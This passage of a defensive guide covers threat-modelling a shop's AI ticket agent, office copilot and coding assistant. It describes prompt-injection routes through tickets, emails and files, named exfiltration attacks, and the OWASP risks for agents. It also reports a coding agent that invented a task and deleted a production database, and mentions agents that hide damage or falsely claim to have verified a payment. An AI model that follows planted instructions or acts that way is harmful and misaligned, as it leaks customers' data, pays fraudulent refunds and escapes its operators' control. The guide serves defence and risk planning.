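| Who can write text that reaches it | Staff, authors of outside packages, anyone who can trigger an error report | Anyone who can email an employee or edit a shared file | Anyone who can send a ticket or place an order |
| What it can access | The shop's code and whatever is on the developer's machine | Everything the employee can open | Customers' orders, help articles and the refund tool |
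| Exit channels | Network connections, code changes and comments | Images and links in answers, saved files, sent messages | Replies to customers and links in them |
| Worst action possible | Add code to the checkout that steals card numbers | Send unpublished accounts to an outsider | Pay a large false refund or reveal customers' records |
| Control that limits it | A sandbox without release keys, and a person who reviews code before release | Keeping the most sensitive files out of its reach | Software that restricts lookups and refunds |
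| Log that would reveal it | Commands run, connections refused and packages added | The sources of each answer and any outside address requested | Every tool call, with the text the agent had read by then |

A table with one column per tool can hide the connections between the tools. If the ticket agent files a bug report whenever a customer complains about the website, and a developer asks the coding assistant to fix the bug, the customer's text reaches a tool that can run commands. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* recommends explicitly defining trust relationships and permissions between agents. In this example, the bug report should carry a label showing that a customer supplied the text, and the assistant should work on the bug in a sandbox.

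The map should also include components from other companies. The agencies describe an organisation whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. This attack doesn't require deceiving a model. The conventional remedies are to check permissions at every call and to separate the agents.

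### What to remove, gate or accept

For each capability, the shop can remove it, gate it by putting a check in front of it, or leave it alone and accept the risk.

The ticket agent's most dangerous capability is searching all customers' records, which it doesn't need to do. The shop can replace the search with a tool that returns only the logged-in customer's orders, with ordinary software supplying the customer's identity. Someone who claims in a ticket to be another customer then can't get that customer's orders. This applies the privilege-drop rule to a customer, and it largely breaks the lethal trifecta because the private data in the agent's context belongs to the person who will receive the reply. Because a sender can forge an email address, the agent should answer emailed tickets with general information only.

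Refunds are worth restricting in software, which can require each one to match an order and go back to the original card, and can hold any refund of £100 or more for an employee to review. The shop can accept the risk that a hostile customer may make the agent write something silly in reply to the customer's own ticket.

The copilot is a bought product, so the shop can't change how it displays images. It can keep draft accounts and acquisition plans in a store that the copilot doesn't search. It can also stop using emailed login codes, which the SearchLeak attack could read. Before changing a supplier's bank details, an employee can phone the supplier, using the number in the signed contract instead of one from an email or a copilot answer. An email could still make the copilot leak an ordinary file. The shop might accept that risk, but a law firm using the same product might not.

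The shop should remove the coding assistant's release keys and its access to the payment system. A developer who didn't give the assistant its task should review new packages and code changes. If the assistant wrecks its sandbox, the team can start another from the repository, so that risk is easy to accept.

The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. Microsoft's advice to security chiefs offers a simpler test, which is to consider when a very new employee should stop and check, and what they should show you. The comparison helps with choosing where to put approval gates, but an agent may need them in places where a person wouldn't, since a new employee would normally know that a customer's letter can't change company policy.

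### Estimating the residual risk

Suppose 500 hostile tickets reach the agent each year, and each has a 0.2% chance of producing a false refund. The shop should then expect 500 × 0.002 = 1 success a year. If the tickets succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Suppose also that a false refund would cost £20,000 without a cap. The shop could buy a filter that halves the success rate, or it could cap refunds at £100 in software. The table assumes that nobody wrongly approves a larger refund.

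| Illustrative case | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further control | 1 | 63% | £20,000 |
| Success rate halved | 0.5 | 39% | £10,000 |
| Refunds capped at £100 | 1 | 63% | £100 |
| Refunds capped, but the true rate is 2% | 10 | Over 99.9% | £1,000 |

The cap removes 99.5% of the expected loss, though it doesn't change the number of successful attacks. It also protects the shop against bad estimates. If the true success rate is ten times the estimate, the expected loss with the cap is still a tenth of the expected loss with the filter at the estimated rate.

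The shop needs a limit on the daily total as well as a cap on each refund, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. Once the total reaches, say, £1,000, a person has to approve each further refund that day. An attacker could still use up the allowance and delay honest customers' refunds, but that is a smaller problem.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each ticket succeeds or fails independently. If the 500 tickets instead arrive in 50 batches of ten identical messages, and all ten in a batch succeed or fail together, the shop should still expect one success a year on average. But the chance of any success falls to about 10%, and a year with any success brings at least ten at once. A limit on the daily total therefore matters more than the average suggests.

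Some losses can't be capped the way refunds can. Once an attacker has a customer's address, the shop can't take it back, so it has to both restrict what the agent can look up and make attacks less likely to succeed. A cheap filter may be worthwhile even if it is the less valuable of the two controls.

Expected loss is also a poor way to rank very different risks. Suppose the coding assistant has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping to put card-stealing code on the checkout, which would cost £5 million. The expected loss is £5,000 a year, a quarter of that from uncapped refunds. But the business would survive the refund fraud after a bad month, while the card theft could close it.

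Microsoft therefore advises teams to prioritize threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the response, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global product. The shop is too small for that argument to apply, but it should also prioritize by impact because it might not survive the worst case. Frequent attacks that do limited harm, such as false refund claims, need automatic controls. Manual review is practical for rare, severe attacks, such as poisoned checkout code.

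### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

The shop can't get its 0.2% from a vendor's test results. Benchmark designers often select attacks that have already worked and allow many attempts at each scenario, whereas the shop's hostile tickets would include crude copies of old attacks and perhaps a few written by someone who had practised on the same product. The shop's real rate could be well below the published one if most attackers are careless, or well above it if one is skilled. The coding results for Claude Opus 5 described earlier show how much the rate depends on the attacker and the model.

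No vendor's test includes the shop's own prompt, order database or refund software. The agencies warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of agent evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly capture real conditions.

The number of hostile tickets is just as uncertain, because the shop can count only those it detects. If it catches 50 a year, it doesn't know whether it missed five or 500. A sensible threat model gives a range for each number and shows whether the decision changes within it. For the shop, capping refunds is the right choice anywhere in the range.

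### Detection and response

Microsoft's March 2026 playbook applies five steps to the case in which an attacker used a web address to slant a finance analyst's news summary. Each step relies on Microsoft's own products, but the tasks aren't specific to them.

| Step | Microsoft products it names | What a firm needs from any supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gain visibility | Defender for Cloud Apps, Purview | A list of the AI tools in use and the sensitive files they can reach |
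| Monitor prompt activity | Purview, CloudAppEvents, Copilot and Foundry guardrails | Records of what the tools read and wrote, and software that removes hidden text |
| Secure access | Entra ID, Defender for Cloud Apps | Limits on which tools and devices can reach internal data |
| Investigate and respond | Sentinel, Purview, Entra ID | A way to search the logs together and block a tool quickly |
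| Continuous oversight | Defender for Cloud Apps, Purview | An up-to-date list of approved tools, and staff who question odd answers |

The playbook is partly an advertisement, and in places it promises too much. According to the playbook, hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries or reveal sensitive context" after the second step. Microsoft's threat-modelling advice is more realistic and treats residual risk as expected in AI systems. A firm that already pays for these products may find the mapping convenient, but it doesn't show that the products detect more attacks than a competitor's would.

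In June, Microsoft introduced a longer playbook for investigating Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Azure AI services. Investigators first establish scope (who used which service and when), then context (what the system accessed and whether that was normal), and only then weigh signals such as an injection alert.

Suppose the shop's finance manager reports that the copilot gave her the wrong bank details for a supplier. The investigator finds her question in the log and lists the files and emails the copilot used to answer it. One of the emails is from an address that the shop has never received mail from before. The investigator then checks which other employees' copilots have used that email, because those employees may also have received the wrong details.

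The log alone may not be enough to investigate an incident. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* reports that the audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and responses, which investigators have to retrieve through other Microsoft tools. The playbook also requires licences for Purview, two Defender products and Sentinel. The shop should find out before an incident which of these it has and how long each keeps its records.

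According to TechInformed, the playbook treats a positive jailbreak flag as a possible attack that someone has to confirm. It suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, though a heavy user or an automated job can produce as many. That threshold would miss the false bank details, because the finance manager asked only one question. A more useful pattern is an alert that a model's response contained a credential, followed within an hour by someone listing the access keys on the same service.

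The June playbook also includes searches for agents that can call outside tools through MCP and for agents that anyone can use without logging in. When an agent that requires no login misbehaves, the investigator may be unable to tell who was using it. The shop's agent has to accept emailed tickets from strangers, which is another reason to restrict what it does with those tickets.

Containing prompt abuse takes different steps from containing an ordinary virus. Microsoft's training material for security teams lists revoking the agent's credentials, isolating the AI service and retrieving the full history of prompts and responses. At the shop, the team would switch off the refund tool first, so the agent could keep answering simple questions while they worked. They would also search the tools' memory, rule files and shared documents for copies of the planted text. The agencies recommend keeping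 earlier versions of an agent so its owners can restore one that worked, and preventing agents from writing to their own logs.

David C gives four steps for the National Cyber Security Centre and ties none of them to a product:

1. Make developers, security teams and whoever owns the risk aware that no product will remove it.
2. Design the system so that ordinary software constrains its actions.
3. Make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data.
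4. Monitor the system, possibly including the model's full input and output.

He warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also warns against vendors who say they can "stop" prompt injection. For the shop, the fourth step means deciding in advance what counts as normal activity, so that 30 attempted refunds stand out if the ticket agent usually makes two tool calls.

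### Government guidance and the OWASP list for agents

The American cyber security agency CISA and its partner agencies published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They divide the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure (the connections between agents, tools and the outside world) and accountability. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

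A strict reading of that guidance rules out the shop's ticket agent, because it handles personal data and money. The shop could comply more closely by having the agent draft replies for staff to send, or it could argue that restricted lookups and a £100 cap have made the task low-risk. The agencies leave some room for this argument because they also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gradually gains access and independence while people continue to supervise it. A firm that makes this argument should write it down, since the guidance doesn't define exactly what counts as low-risk.

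The guidance is thorough, but it lists dozens of measures without ranking them. Some, such as requiring an agent to prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, are beyond most small firms. Others, such as having a person review any request to delete logs, cost little and would help the shop immediately.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is easier to use as a checklist. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released it in December with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. Its review board includes representatives of the American standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, defines the ten risks. The right-hand column below applies them to the shop.

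| Risk | How it could appear at the shop |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A ticket replaces the agent's goal with the attacker's |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its refund tool, within its permissions, to pay a false claim |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful key passes from one agent to another that shouldn't have it |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A developer installs a malicious skill or MCP server |
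| Unexpected code execution | The coding assistant runs a command from a poisoned file |
| Memory and context poisoning | The copilot stores false bank details and repeats them weeks later |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges a message from the ticket agent to the coding assistant |
| Cascading failures | One agent's false stock alert leads others to cancel orders |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | The copilot wrongly states that it has verified a payment, and a manager approves it |
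| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its task and hides the damage |

The categories overlap, so a single poisoned ticket could involve the first three. Ticking off all ten doesn't prove the shop is safe, but the list may prompt someone to ask about a path they had forgotten. Some of the examples Sotiropoulos uses, including EchoLeak, are researchers' demonstrations, so TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* is only partly right to describe the list as built from real incidents.

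In Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent, a coding agent on the Replit platform invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, with no attacker involved. Taking production access away from the shop's coding assistant would prevent the same kind of accident as well as an attack, so the control would be worth having even if models became immune to injection.

OWASP's 2026 list for LLM applications takes the same approach. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project took over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend the project's guidance to enforcement while an agent is running.

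### Whether to wait for a fix

Tight limits can cost more than the losses they prevent. Suppose the shop receives 40,000 tickets a year and an employee spends two minutes checking each reply. That takes more than 1,300 hours, and the wages would far exceed the £100 expected loss from injection in the earlier example, where refunds were capped. Employees also make mistakes and fall for scams, so a firm should compare the agent with the people who would otherwise do the work.

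Security worries are already slowing adoption. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that many organisations cite the lack of strong security standards for agents when they delay or abandon projects. It quotes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, which says such concerns in American government agencies "hinder adoption today".

The small number of clear prompt injection incidents also favours a more relaxed approach. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP collected 7,714 AI security incidents for its 2026 list for LLM applications, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for about 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%, and prompt injection came first because of the votes. OWASP has an explanation for the low count, but a firm can still reasonably give the count some weight.

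Models are improving quickly too. Opus 5, for example, resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's July tests. A shop that waits a year to deploy its ticket agent might get a more resistant model. For a tool with access to something irreplaceable, waiting may well be the best choice.

But nobody can say when, if ever, a complete fix will arrive. In *AI security policy*, a working draft from July, ekr (2026) writes that no one presently knows how to eliminate the risk of an attacker deliberately triggering misbehaviour. Waiting for a fix also has risks. Employees who can't use an approved tool may use an unapproved one, which is how the attack in Microsoft's March playbook begins. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI to improve their cyber security, less than three months after its warnings about agents.

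The case for deploying now and adding controls later is weaker, because it relies on the model improving before a serious attack and on attackers not improving at the same pace. Some controls also take much less work to build at the start. The shop can write a refund cap in an afternoon, but it may need months to separate an agent from a database that ten other systems have come to depend on.

For some uses, the risk is acceptable without further safeguards. If the shop's staff use an AI tool to summarise public cooking news for an internal newsletter, and the tool can't access private data or take actions, a planted instruction might produce a misleading paragraph, which an editor can correct the following week.

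### Evidence for relaxing a control

The strongest reason to remove the refund cap would be that other software now enforces the same limit. A new model's better benchmark score isn't enough. If the card processor refused any refund larger than the original payment, the shop could drop its own check for that. Likewise, if the copilot's maker stopped it from displaying any outside images, the shop could close that entry in its threat model, though it would still have to consider links and saved files.

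Tests of the shop's own system can also help if the testers know the defences and revise their attacks after each failure. A small test is weak evidence that attacks rarely succeed. To have 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.2%, the shop would need about 1,500 independent attempts without a success, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 5%. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like those tested.

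The approval records are harder to interpret. If employees approved all 2,000 large refunds the agent proposed last year, there may have been no attacks, or nobody may have read the requests. The shop can test whether employees check the requests by adding a few harmless false ones and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the approval step provides little protection, and the shop should replace it with a better one before giving the agent more freedom.

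GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The shop could raise the refund limit from £100 to £150 for a tenth of tickets, watch the results for three months and be ready to restore the old limit. Changing one control at a time makes it easier to tell what caused any new problem.

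### When to review the threat model

The shop should review its threat model whenever someone connects a new tool, data source or skill, switches on memory, or widens an agent's permissions. It should also review it after an incident, a near miss or a published attack on a product it uses. A new model calls for a review too, even if its maker describes it as safer, because resistance to attacks sometimes falls from one version to the next.

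These triggers aren't enough for hosted products, because a vendor can change the model or add a feature, such as the file saving that one ReLeak attack used, without the customer doing anything. The shop should also recheck every entry in the table of tools on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.
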